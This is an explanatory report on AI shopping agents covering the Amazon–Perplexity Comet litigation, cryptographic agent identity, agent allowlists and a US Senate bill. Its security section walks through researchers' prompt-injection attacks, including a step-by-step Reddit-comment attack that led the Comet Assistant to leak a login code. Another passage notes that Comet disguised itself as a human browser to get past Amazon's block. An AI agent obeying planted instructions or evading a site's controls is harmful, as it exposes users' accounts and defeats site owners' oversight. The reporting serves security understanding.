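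An honest string would have let Amazon block the Assistant as easily as trace its mistakes. And honesty alone wouldn't have got the Assistant in, because Amazon's terms limit agents to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. An agent that obeyed them could compare printer inks but couldn't log in and buy one. Perplexity therefore had little to gain by complying. But no shop can enforce even a fair rule if agents pose as people. (A user-agent string is also easy to fake, unlike a cryptographic signature.)

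Kaba's letter says the disguise interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Kaba also complains that the Assistant may not choose the best price or delivery method, and doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Those shortcomings are reasons to stop using Comet, but customers can make that decision themselves.

In its public statement, Amazon compares Comet to food delivery apps, which "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits Buy with Pro better than Comet, because a delivery app is an intermediary between the restaurant and the diner, whereas a Comet user orders from Amazon through an ordinary customer account.

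### Advertising and Amazon's own agents

Amazon's complaint also objects to false ad views, which Kaba's letter hadn't mentioned four days earlier. Advertisers on Amazon pay for people to see their ads. When the Assistant opens a page, the ads may load with nobody looking at them, so Amazon has to filter out these views before it bills the advertisers. This extra work is a reason to make agents identify themselves, since filtering would then be easy, but it doesn't justify refusing agents that do so.

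Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising business. Amazon disputes this and says its concern was a worse shopping experience, according to Yona, in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, up 22% in a year. In its complaint, it claims more than $260,000 in damages, about as much as it earned from advertising every two minutes that quarter. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that Amazon has much more to lose from shoppers who no longer see ads than it has spent dealing with Comet.

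Perplexity has a commercial interest in data and advertising too. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said in 2025 that one reason to build a browser was to learn what people do outside Perplexity's app. PPC Land quotes him as saying the company planned to use this information to build better user profiles and might show ads.

Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025. One of them, Seller Assistant, monitors merchants' accounts and manages their stock and advertising campaigns, so it doesn't compete with Comet for shoppers. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). But even without its own agents, Amazon would have a reason to keep out an agent that ignores ads.

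Amazon hasn't ruled out working with other companies' agents. Customer Experience Dive quotes Amazon as saying that it will "find ways to partner", but that outside agents currently lack shopping histories and often get prices wrong. This criticism applies better to agents that work from outside a customer's account than to the Assistant in Comet, which sees the same prices and order history as the customer.

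### How dangerous was Comet?

Perplexity knew before it launched Comet that prompt injection could be a problem. It had hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser, and the company's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail.

After the launch, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated an attack that began with a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment. A user who opened the page only had to ask the Assistant to summarise it. The Assistant then did the following:

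1. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account.
2. It started a login with that address, so that Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code.
3. It opened the user's Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, which let the attacker take over the Perplexity account.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw two days after they reported it. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August 2025 suggested that a later fix had worked. The researchers published their findings a week later, then discovered that Comet was still partly vulnerable. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw.

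Researchers soon found other vulnerabilities. In late August, the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could put commands in a web link and use them to steal emails and calendar entries. Perplexity reportedly replied that it saw "no security impact". In October, Brave showed that the Assistant would obey faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person could hardly see in a screenshot. Perplexity's security team then acknowledged that prompt injection was an unsolved problem across the industry.

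Other browser agents had the same weakness. Anthropic tested its own, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Newer models resist attacks much better, but the comparison suggests that a safety rule should cover every agent. Amazon's strongest reason for singling out Comet is that Amazon couldn't tell when the Assistant was in control.

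Keeping Comet off Amazon would have prevented only some attacks. It wouldn't have stopped the Reddit attack, which never involved Amazon. But text on another website could cause the Assistant to open Amazon and order something, and a ban would stop that order. Requiring the customer to confirm each purchase and any new delivery address would also prevent unwanted orders, although it wouldn't stop the Assistant from passing on private information.

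These were researchers' demonstrations, not thefts from customers. Amazon's evidence in court was also weak. According to Smith, only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that it had since dealt with them. The opinion mentions no customer who lost money or data through Comet. Such losses may still have occurred, particularly since a victim might not know how a thief got in.

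Amazon may be able to produce better evidence. Its engineers found a way to distinguish Comet's traffic from that of ordinary customers, so it could compare rates of disputed orders, returns and account takeovers in the two groups. Comet's users may differ from other shoppers, but a large gap would still support Amazon's case much better than a list of possible attacks.

### Why two courts disagreed

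The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. When Congress passed it in 1984, it protected mainly government and financial computers, but it now covers any computer used in interstate commerce. Violators can be prosecuted, and victims can sue them. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

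On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She had earlier called whether to grant one a close question. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems, or using any accounts to do so. It also ordered Perplexity to delete the customer data its agents had collected. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney paused it for a week and the appeals court then extended the pause.

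| Question | District court, March 2026 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accesses Amazon's computers? | Perplexity, through Comet | The user, with the Assistant as a tool |
| Is the user's permission enough? | No, Amazon must also agree | Not decided |
| Would Amazon suffer irreparable harm? | Yes, because Perplexity would continue | Amazon's evidence is weak |
| Whom does the public interest favour? | Amazon | Perplexity |

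Chesney relied on the 2016 decision *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day (2026). Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and with its users' consent it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the appeals court held it liable. Perplexity had also continued after Amazon told it to stop, so Chesney found that the customers' consent wasn't enough.

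She counted the hours Amazon's staff spent on tools to block Comet towards the $5,000 loss threshold. On that approach, almost any large company could reach it by trying to keep an agent out.

On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, unanimously reversed her decision. They first considered who had accessed the computer, a question the court in *Power Ventures* had not discussed.

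The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't break the law itself. The judges thought the user, rather than Perplexity, had used it to enter Amazon's computers, because Perplexity didn't enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

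The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser.

This concern about customers is the most persuasive part of the opinion. The distinction between Perplexity and its user is less clear. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address at checkout, but autofill enters only what the customer has saved, while Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant around the site. The judges recognised that the Assistant was more active than an earlier browser extension that only recorded the pages Facebook sent to its users. They left open whether Perplexity might exercise enough control in another case to be the one gaining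 access, but didn't say how much control that would take.

McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, having earlier called Chesney's decision a "shockingly poor effort". The digital rights group EFF, whose brief supplied the technical description the judges adopted, says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers. The judges decided only that Amazon probably can't use these two anti-hacking laws to keep Comet out, and did not require Amazon to let it in.

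### What Amazon can still do

The opinion notes that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its own customers. Enforcing those terms can be a powerful alternative to the CFAA. In 2022, the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn over collecting public profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

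The hiQ case isn't an exact precedent, because hiQ itself had broken the agreement. With Comet, the customer is the one who agreed to Amazon's terms, and suing customers would be bad for business. Amazon might instead argue that Perplexity wrongly induces customers to break their contracts. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, lists this claim, tortious interference, among those still open to Amazon, along with trespass and circumvention of technical protections. Amazon would presumably base the circumvention claim on the version of Comet that got past its block.

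Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees problems whichever side wins. In comments published with McCarthy's article, he says people shouldn't have to study the terms of every website they visit to avoid legal trouble. But Amazon stated clearly that it didn't want this agent. Websites also need some legal power to fend off attacks, though he expects them to claim more than they need.

Goldman also recalls Ticketmaster's successful 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. A court could hold an agent's maker responsible if it gives this kind of continuing help. Until judges define how much help is too much, small developers will struggle to know whether their products are legal.

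Amazon can also keep blocking agents by technical means, such as looking for unusual patterns of clicks or limiting how quickly one visitor may open pages. A startup can disguise its agent again after each block, but this costs both companies money, and stricter detection may lock out some human customers. Amazon doesn't have to publish its detection rules or hear an appeal, so a developer may have even less chance to contest a technical block than a written ban.

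The ruling gives less protection to agents that don't work through the user's computer. Many companies could run the agent's browser on their own servers, but their computers would then contact Amazon directly, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* identifies as a greater legal risk. Buy with Pro would probably have been riskier for Perplexity than Comet for the same reason, and because Perplexity also managed the accounts.

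This legal distinction doesn't reflect how much danger customers face. The Reddit attack worked in the arrangement the judges accepted, because the Assistant could use every site where the user was logged in. An agent on a company's server that could reach only one shop might expose much less. Developers who want to avoid the CFAA now have a reason to run agents in the user's browser, even when running them on a server would be safer.

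On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its petition, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon argued the three judges had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's decision. Amazon also said the judges had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026).

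On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That ruling sent the case back to the district court and concerned only a preliminary injunction, so Amazon can still try to prove that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the early evidence showed.

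### How other shops treat agents

Amazon's written rules allow agents that identify themselves, so they fall between eBay's ban on agents that buy for people and Shopify's requirement of human review. But if those agents have to stay out of customers' accounts, a customer who wants an agent to place an order is in much the same position as on eBay.

September 2025 research described by PPC Land found that major UK and US retailers generally welcomed agents, with Amazon the main exception. Retailers may become less welcoming as more of their customers use agents. The analyst Eric Seufert argues that shopping through agents conflicts with retailers' wish to control the customer relationship and earn advertising money from their own data.

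A refusal by Amazon, which has more than 300 million customers, also matters more than one by a small shop. If a small shop turns away an agent, the customer can often buy the same ink elsewhere. But an agent that can't use Amazon is much less useful, and many people may not bother to install it. The Ninth Circuit didn't consider whether this amounts to illegal foreclosure. Unless Congress creates a right to use an agent, Perplexity would have to rely on antitrust law, which rarely forces a company to deal with a rival.

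Shopify's rule would address several of Amazon's concerns if Amazon also required agents to identify themselves. For scarce goods such as concert tickets, a shop could limit how many each customer may buy, whether or not they use an agent. These measures would not stop an attacker from stealing private information through the agent, so Amazon could reasonably also require agents to be tested for resistance to prompt injection.

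Amazon would still lose advertising revenue when agents skip its ads. It could charge the agents' makers a fee to cover the loss, but Meta's charges on WhatsApp show that a fee can be high enough to keep most rivals out.

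## Signed identities and lists of trusted agents on the web

A shop that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to identify each one. The user-agent string at issue in the Comet dispute is too easy to fake. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests cryptographically instead. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, combines these signatures with a list of agents it has approved. Visa and Mastercard are doing much the same for payments.

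### How an agent signs a request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Their draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and its details may still change.

Suppose a company runs a shopping agent called Basket from its own servers and owns the domain basket.example.

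1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its domain.
2. Before Basket asks a shop for a page, it uses the private key to sign part of the request. The signature must cover the shop's domain and the address of Basket's keys, and it has an expiry time.
3. Basket sends the request with the signature, a note of what the signature covers, and the address of its keys.
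4. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
5. The shop applies its own policy, which may be to admit Basket, slow it down or block it.

With signed identities, a shop and an agent don't need any earlier relationship, whereas with passwords an agent would need a separate one for every site. Signed identities also work better than IP addresses for recognising agents, because many agents run on rented servers whose addresses belong to a cloud company.

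Meunier and Major advise shops not to count a check as passed or failed if they can't complete it, for instance because basket.example is offline.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender of the original request held a private key matching one that basket.example publishes. It leaves most of a shop's other questions open:

| What the shop may want to know | What a valid signature shows |
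|---|---|
| Is this the same party as last week? | Yes, if the key address is the same |
| Who runs the agent? | Only which address vouches for its key |
| Is the agent safe? | Nothing |
| Did the user agree to this purchase? | Nothing |
| Is someone resending an old request? | Only that the signature hasn't expired |

If a planted product review tricks Basket into changing the delivery address, Basket will sign that request too, and the signature will be valid.

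Copied requests are a risk because the minimum signature covers the shop's domain but not the page or the contents of the order. Anyone who obtained a request signed this way could attach its signature to a different request to the same shop until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and agents can reduce the risk by signing more of each request. A stolen private key is more serious. The company can remove the matching public key from its site, but shops that have stored a copy will accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh that copy, which would take up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

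A dishonest operator can also abandon one domain and start again under another, so signatures are more useful for an allowlist than for a list of known bad agents.

Meunier and Major say a shop learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, because most requests are unsigned. Some companies are stricter. Edge, which offers websites a test to tell people from software, says it always treats anonymous automation "aggressively".

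### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* gives two conditions for joining the company's list of verified bots. An agent must identify itself honestly, through Web Bot Auth or an older method based on IP addresses. It must also behave well, which includes following each site's published instructions for bots, keeping its request rate reasonable and not evading site owners' preferences.

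Developers apply through an online form, and the policy mentions no fee. If Cloudflare rejects an application, its dashboard doesn't show the reason, so the developer has to ask Cloudflare Support. The policy sets no deadline for decisions and describes no appeal.

Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* required bots to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains to be listed. That was hard on newcomers, who might need the listing to reach that much traffic. The current policy has no such minimum.

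Cloudflare can remove an agent if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, if an attacker takes over its IP addresses, or if it has unpatched vulnerabilities. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so a strict reading of the last criterion could disqualify almost all AI agents.

Being on Cloudflare's list no longer guarantees a bot access to a site. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced that Cloudflare would still block unlisted bots by default, but that each site's settings would determine which kinds of listed bot could enter. From 15 September, new sites would by default admit search crawlers but block agents on pages with advertisements. FutureCIO (2026) reported that the same defaults would apply to existing free customers who hadn't updated their settings.

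Lee and Becker's reason is that a site owner who shows an advertisement wants a person to see it. This commercial reason, much like the one Perplexity attributes to Amazon, applies to safe and unsafe agents alike. Site owners can change the setting, but many with small sites probably won't.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in agents, because its developer platform runs automated programs for thousands of customers. It may therefore be judging agents that run on competing platforms. There is no sign that it has favoured its own customers, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to give rejected applicants an explanation automatically.

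### What the card networks require

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop uses an agent's public key to check that a request is authentic and unaltered. The main difference from Web Bot Auth is that Visa has approved the agent beforehand.

To connect an agent directly, a developer needs a business identifier from Visa and a registration that lets Visa check the agent's signature whenever the agent requests payment credentials. The developer must also set up passkeys, which let customers approve purchases on their own devices. Visa tests the connection in three stages and must approve the move from each stage to the next. Connecting to the first stage takes about ten business days.

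A small developer can instead join through an "agent enabler", a company that manages the connection for several agents. The enabler must still give Visa the developer's legal name and website, plus either a business number, such as a VAT number, or details of its relationship with a bank that processes card payments.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also admits only registered agents. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Fourez (2025) explains that shops can check Web Bot Auth signatures through the network that delivers their web pages, without any new programming. The agent then enters a special code in the ordinary card fields at checkout. Fourez says this will let shops admit Mastercard-approved agents while "blocking untrusted traffic", but he doesn't give the criteria for approval.

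Neither Visa's developer guide nor Fourez's announcement lists a fee, grounds for removal or a way to appeal. The networks may cover these in their contracts with developers, but developers would want to know them before deciding whether to apply.

It is easier to measure who can use agent payments than how many people do. In July, Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases involving more than 30 European card issuers and named four participating merchants (lastminute.com, Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot), but it didn't say how many purchases agents had made. Eco reports that Mastercard finished enabling Agent Pay for all its US cardholders in November 2025, though this doesn't mean many of them use it.

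### Two purchases

Suppose a man in Madrid asks Basket to buy a board game for less than €50. Basket is on Cloudflare's list and enrolled with Visa. The man has already linked his card, so Basket holds a token instead of the card number. He approves the instruction with a passkey on his phone.

Basket visits a shop that uses Cloudflare and allows agents. Cloudflare checks Basket's signature and lets it in. Basket chooses a game and asks Visa for payment credentials. Visa checks that the request comes from a registered agent, and Basket pays. The man's bank can link the payment to him and to his instruction.

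His neighbour wants the same game but uses a free, open-source agent on her own laptop. Volunteers maintain it, and they have no company.

Signing is already awkward. The volunteers can't put one private key in every copy of the program, because anyone who downloaded it could extract the key and impersonate all the other users. The neighbour could buy a domain and publish her own key, but every shop she visited could then recognise her by it. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person.

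If she signs anyway, Cloudflare's filter stops her agent because it isn't on the list, even though her signature is valid. The signature also identifies the agent as a bot. If it sent no signature and worked through her normal browser, Cloudflare might mistake it for a person. Signing could therefore reduce her agent's access, although Lee and Becker want honesty to increase it.

Suppose the shop's owner changes the settings and lets her agent in. The agent still can't get agent credentials from Visa, because the volunteers have no business number or payment-processing bank. It could use a card saved in her account with the shop, and Visa might treat this as an ordinary purchase. But if the shop accepted only Visa-approved agents, she would have to buy the game herself.

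Her agent failed because it had no company behind it, and nobody had tested whether it was safe. A milder rule would let unlisted agents browse at a limited speed and require the customer to confirm the payment.

### Who pays when an enrolled agent buys the wrong thing

Enrolment doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. TinyFish's company newsletter, *Market Pulse*, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $500 at travel merchants and books the wrong flight. The card was valid, the agent stayed within the limit, and the merchant did its job. A bank handling the dispute would normally ask whether the customer authorised the payment, but that question doesn't resolve this case.

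In the United States, a customer who gives an agent access to an account may count as having consented even if the agent goes too far, according to another TinyFish newsletter. Mastercard's public guide to disputes had no separate category for agents in May 2026. Worldpay, a payment processor, says it remains largely unresolved how merchants, card issuers and agent companies should divide losses when a dispute goes beyond simple fraud.

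Mastercard is trying to provide better evidence with Verifiable Intent, which it introduced in March 2026. The standard links a customer's identity and instructions to the outcome of the purchase in a tamper-resistant record, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports. This record would help if the customer had asked for a particular flight, but much less if the instruction was as vague as "find me something nice".

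American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers. This benefits customers, but it also gives them a reason to avoid unregistered agents, even ones that make fewer mistakes.

### Do shared lists reduce fraud?

The practical case for shared lists is strong. More than 175 million merchant locations accept Visa, and Visa's *From bot to buyer* argues that merchants can't build a separate connection for every AI company. With a shared list, a developer can enrol once and reach many merchants.

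Signatures should also make it much harder to impersonate a listed agent. An attacker would have to steal its private key or reuse a signature before it expired.

None of the companies has published evidence that its scheme has reduced fraud. Visa says it prevented $40 billion in fraud of all kinds between October 2022 and September 2023, before its Trusted Agent Protocol existed. VentureBeat repeats that figure in its report on the protocol. A criminal with a stolen card can also avoid the agent checks by shopping without an agent.

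Visa and Mastercard could compare disputed payments at shops before and after the shops began checking signatures, and do the same over that period for similar shops that hadn't started. Comparing enrolled agents with unenrolled ones would be less informative, because honest companies are more likely to enrol their agents.

### Control over entry to many sites

Removal from a shared list harms an agent far more than losing access to one shop. The threat of losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth", strongly discourages abuse, but an agent removed by mistake would be harmed just as much. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes Cloudflare's programme as both quality control for its customers and gatekeeping on the wider web, and that description seems fair.

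The signature standard allows more than one list of trusted agents. Cloudflare has proposed an open format in which any organisation can publish its own list and site owners can choose among them, as PPC Land explains. A consumer group could list agents it had tested, including open-source ones, and a US Senate bill would create a public register. But competition between lists will have little effect if most site owners keep the one that comes with their filtering service.

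The card networks have an incentive to establish their lists early. 451 Research, an analyst firm, says Visa is trying to secure its position before standards and competitive roles become entrenched. Visa may well run a good registry, but shops and developers could find it hard to leave if Visa later raised its fees or tightened its rules.

Anonymity is harder to preserve. A person can usually browse a shop without giving a name, but an agent that uses Web Bot Auth has to identify itself publicly. Users of a large company's agent can stay hidden among millions of others, which isn't possible for someone who runs their own agent. Lee and Becker admit that their system may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Web Bot Auth doesn't provide anonymous authentication, but they suggest exploring private rate limiting, which would let a site limit a visitor's requests without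 learning who the visitor is.

### When shared blocking could break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If thousands of shops separately buy Cloudflare's filter because they want fewer bots, they haven't necessarily agreed to exclude anyone. The legal risk would be much greater if several large shops agreed to block agents that compare their prices, or asked the operator of a shared list to remove those agents.

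*When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, argues that software can take the place of a meeting between competitors. It cites the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, RealPage accepted limits on this practice without admitting liability. The comparison is imperfect because a list of trusted agents needn't contain competitors' secrets or affect prices directly. But it suggests that the companies behind a list could be liable even if a program does the blocking.

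FBT Gibbons proposes asking whether a company applies its rule equally. A shop that lets in its own agent without registration but makes competing agents pass a difficult check would have trouble defending the check as fraud control. The firm also warns that requirements that each seem reasonable can together exclude a competitor. For example, Cloudflare and Visa each have an understandable reason for their requirements, but a shop that used both would turn the neighbour's agent away.

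The *Trinko* decision makes a US case difficult when one company refuses an agent by itself. FBT Gibbons thinks a later ruling against Apple may help excluded developers. A court had ordered Apple to let apps direct customers to outside payment methods, and Apple responded with a 27% commission and discouraging warnings. In December 2025, an appeals court upheld a contempt finding against Apple. FBT Gibbons concludes that companies can't defend a restriction by pointing to an alternative that no sensible business would use. But no similar court order requires Cloudflare or the card networks to admit agents.

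European authorities have been more willing to act, as the WhatsApp case shows, but that case concerned one dominant company and a written ban. Proving that several companies had excluded an agent through technical filters would be harder, especially if the developer did not know which filter had blocked it. Shops and list operators could make such disputes easier to resolve by telling a blocked agent which rule it failed and who applied it.

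## The AI AGENT Act: a public register of agents

Cloudflare and the card networks decide which agents go on their own lists. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would give control of a list to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the public agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The largest online platforms would have to admit registered agents that their users chose, unless an agent failed the platform's security standards. Developers of refused agents would get written reasons and could appeal to the FTC. It is less clear how thoroughly anyone would check an agent before it got in.

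### From discussion draft to S. 5051

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and invited comments. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no co-sponsors and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the bill to change in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

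The introduced bill, S. 5051, seems to keep the draft's main provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same basic rights, duties and registration system in both. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) summarizes the introduced bill by repeating the list from the draft's announcement almost word for word. The numbers and quotations below come from the June text, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and some details may differ in S. 5051.

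Warner proposed a similar bill, the ACCESS Act, which he first introduced in 2019 according to DLA Piper (2026). It would have let people appoint a third party to manage their social media settings. Congress didn't pass the 2023 version, *To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs* (U.S. Senate, 2023), even though its two Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors gave it more support than S. 5051 started with.

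### Why let users choose their agents?

Warner's main argument is that platforms could limit competition by holding back rival agents or steering users to their own products (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). His bill would be the kind of market rule that *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* called for.

Goodman (2026) describes precedents in telephone law in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. In its 1968 Carterfone decision, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that telephone monopolies had to let customers connect their own devices. A 1996 law let people keep their phone numbers when they changed carriers. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, credits these rules with creating choice and encouraging innovation in related markets, eventually including the internet.

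The telephone case also offers a precedent for a public register. In the 1970s, the FCC began registering equipment that met its technical standards, so the phone company no longer decided which devices were safe for its network. Unlike a telephone, though, an agent that passes a test may behave differently as soon as it reads a new web page.

### What a user could delegate

Under the draft, anyone who uses a large platform could appoint one or more agents to manage their purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Smaller shops could still refuse all agents. The draft covers retail, communications and information services, explicitly including AI services, so ChatGPT might have to admit other companies' agents.

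Each large platform would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If its own agent used such an interface, the platform would have to give competing agents a functionally equivalent one. It would also break the law if it changed the interface or its terms with the "substantial effect" of unreasonably denying access. Under this wording, excluded developers could win without proving the platform's motive.

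Davis Wright Tremaine compares the interface to a separate door for agents and notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser. Perplexity's Comet works that way, so the bill wouldn't directly settle Perplexity's dispute with Amazon. Perplexity could register and gain a right of access, which the Ninth Circuit didn't give it. Its chief executive had said it might use customers' shopping data for profiles or advertising, but registering would rule that out. Amazon might also argue that it could refuse Comet until Perplexity registered, because the draft lets platforms refuse unregistered companies' agents.

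### What agents would owe their users

An agent would have to protect its user's data and use it only for the service the user asked for. It couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act as carefully as a sensible person would in the same position, record its actions as it took them, and show the user those records on request. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent would owe the user the same duties.

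Users couldn't waive these duties, so a company couldn't remove them in its terms of service. It could still charge users a fee. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* suggests that the company might also earn money from advertising that doesn't depend on tracking people, or from sales commissions, as long as the agent puts the user first.

### What platforms would keep

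A platform could limit how often an agent can make requests and charge for requests above the limit. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The platform would have to publish its limits and fees and keep them proportionate to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of giving access. A developer could ask the FTC to review them. Under a rule like this, Meta would have had to justify what it charges AI assistants for WhatsApp messages in Brazil. Amazon probably couldn't charge agents for the advertising revenue it loses, since that isn't a cost of providing access.

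Platforms would also set their own privacy and security standards for agents. These would have to follow industry best practice and be reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or its users' data. Each platform would file its standards with the FTC, which would publish them.

The register therefore wouldn't replace the platforms' own lists. A registered developer could still face different standards at every large platform, and a platform wouldn't have to admit it even if an independent body had certified it. Small developers would have an easier time if platforms had to accept certification as proof of security unless they could identify a specific threat it didn't cover.

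### One refusal, step by step

Suppose three people in Ohio make Larder, an agent that reorders household supplies. They have registered with the FTC, and a customer appoints Larder to shop at a large retailer. The retailer's published standards require agents to resist instructions planted in product reviews. In the retailer's test, a fake review tricks Larder into changing a delivery address, so the retailer refuses it. Under the draft, the procedure would be as follows:

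1. The retailer tells the company why Larder failed the standard.
2. The retailer reports the basis for the refusal to the FTC. The report becomes public, without personal or commercially sensitive information.
3. The company gets 14 calendar days to meet the standard. Meanwhile, the retailer can keep Larder out until the company shows that it complies.
4. The company can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by the retailer.

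The number 14 is in square brackets in the draft, which usually means the drafters haven't settled it. Two weeks is enough to add a confirmation step for new addresses but may be far too short to make the model itself harder to fool. The draft also leaves unclear what happens if the company finishes on day 20. It sets no deadline for the retailer to send its reasons or for the FTC to decide the appeal, so Larder could lose its customers while waiting.

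US courts apply the "arbitrary, capricious" test to government agencies, which get some deference because they have expertise and a duty to the public. A retailer with its own shopping agent has a weaker claim to that deference. The last ground for appeal is more useful to the company, because a retailer with no evidence for its refusal should lose. But the draft provides only that the FTC "may" grant access, so a successful appeal wouldn't guarantee it.

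The public reports could be as valuable as the appeals, because researchers could use them to check whether platforms refuse direct competitors more often than other developers and whether they apply the same standard to everyone. Few companies that now keep lists publish anything comparable.

However, a platform might be able to avoid the whole procedure by refusing an agent on a separate ground, that it "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". The draft doesn't require a notice, a report or a chance to fix the problem in those cases, and the developer could complain to the FTC only through the general complaints process. A platform that wanted to exclude a competitor would therefore have a reason to describe two bad orders as repeated fraud. The draft could easily close this gap by requiring the same written reasons for every refusal, even if the platform could still block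 a suspected fraudster immediately.

### Does registration screen anything?

Warner's office says registration would keep out malicious apps that pretend to serve their users. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. But the FTC could let companies register through self-attestation, in which they simply declare that they meet the requirements. A developer willing to deceive Facebook would probably have been willing to deceive the FTC too.

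Self-attestation would still have some effect. An honest company would have to read the duties and consider whether it met them. A company that broke its promises could be fined separately for each affected user, so one fault affecting 10,000 people could count as 10,000 violations. Such fines should worry a business with money and staff in the United States, but they would do little to deter a criminal abroad who registered under a false name.

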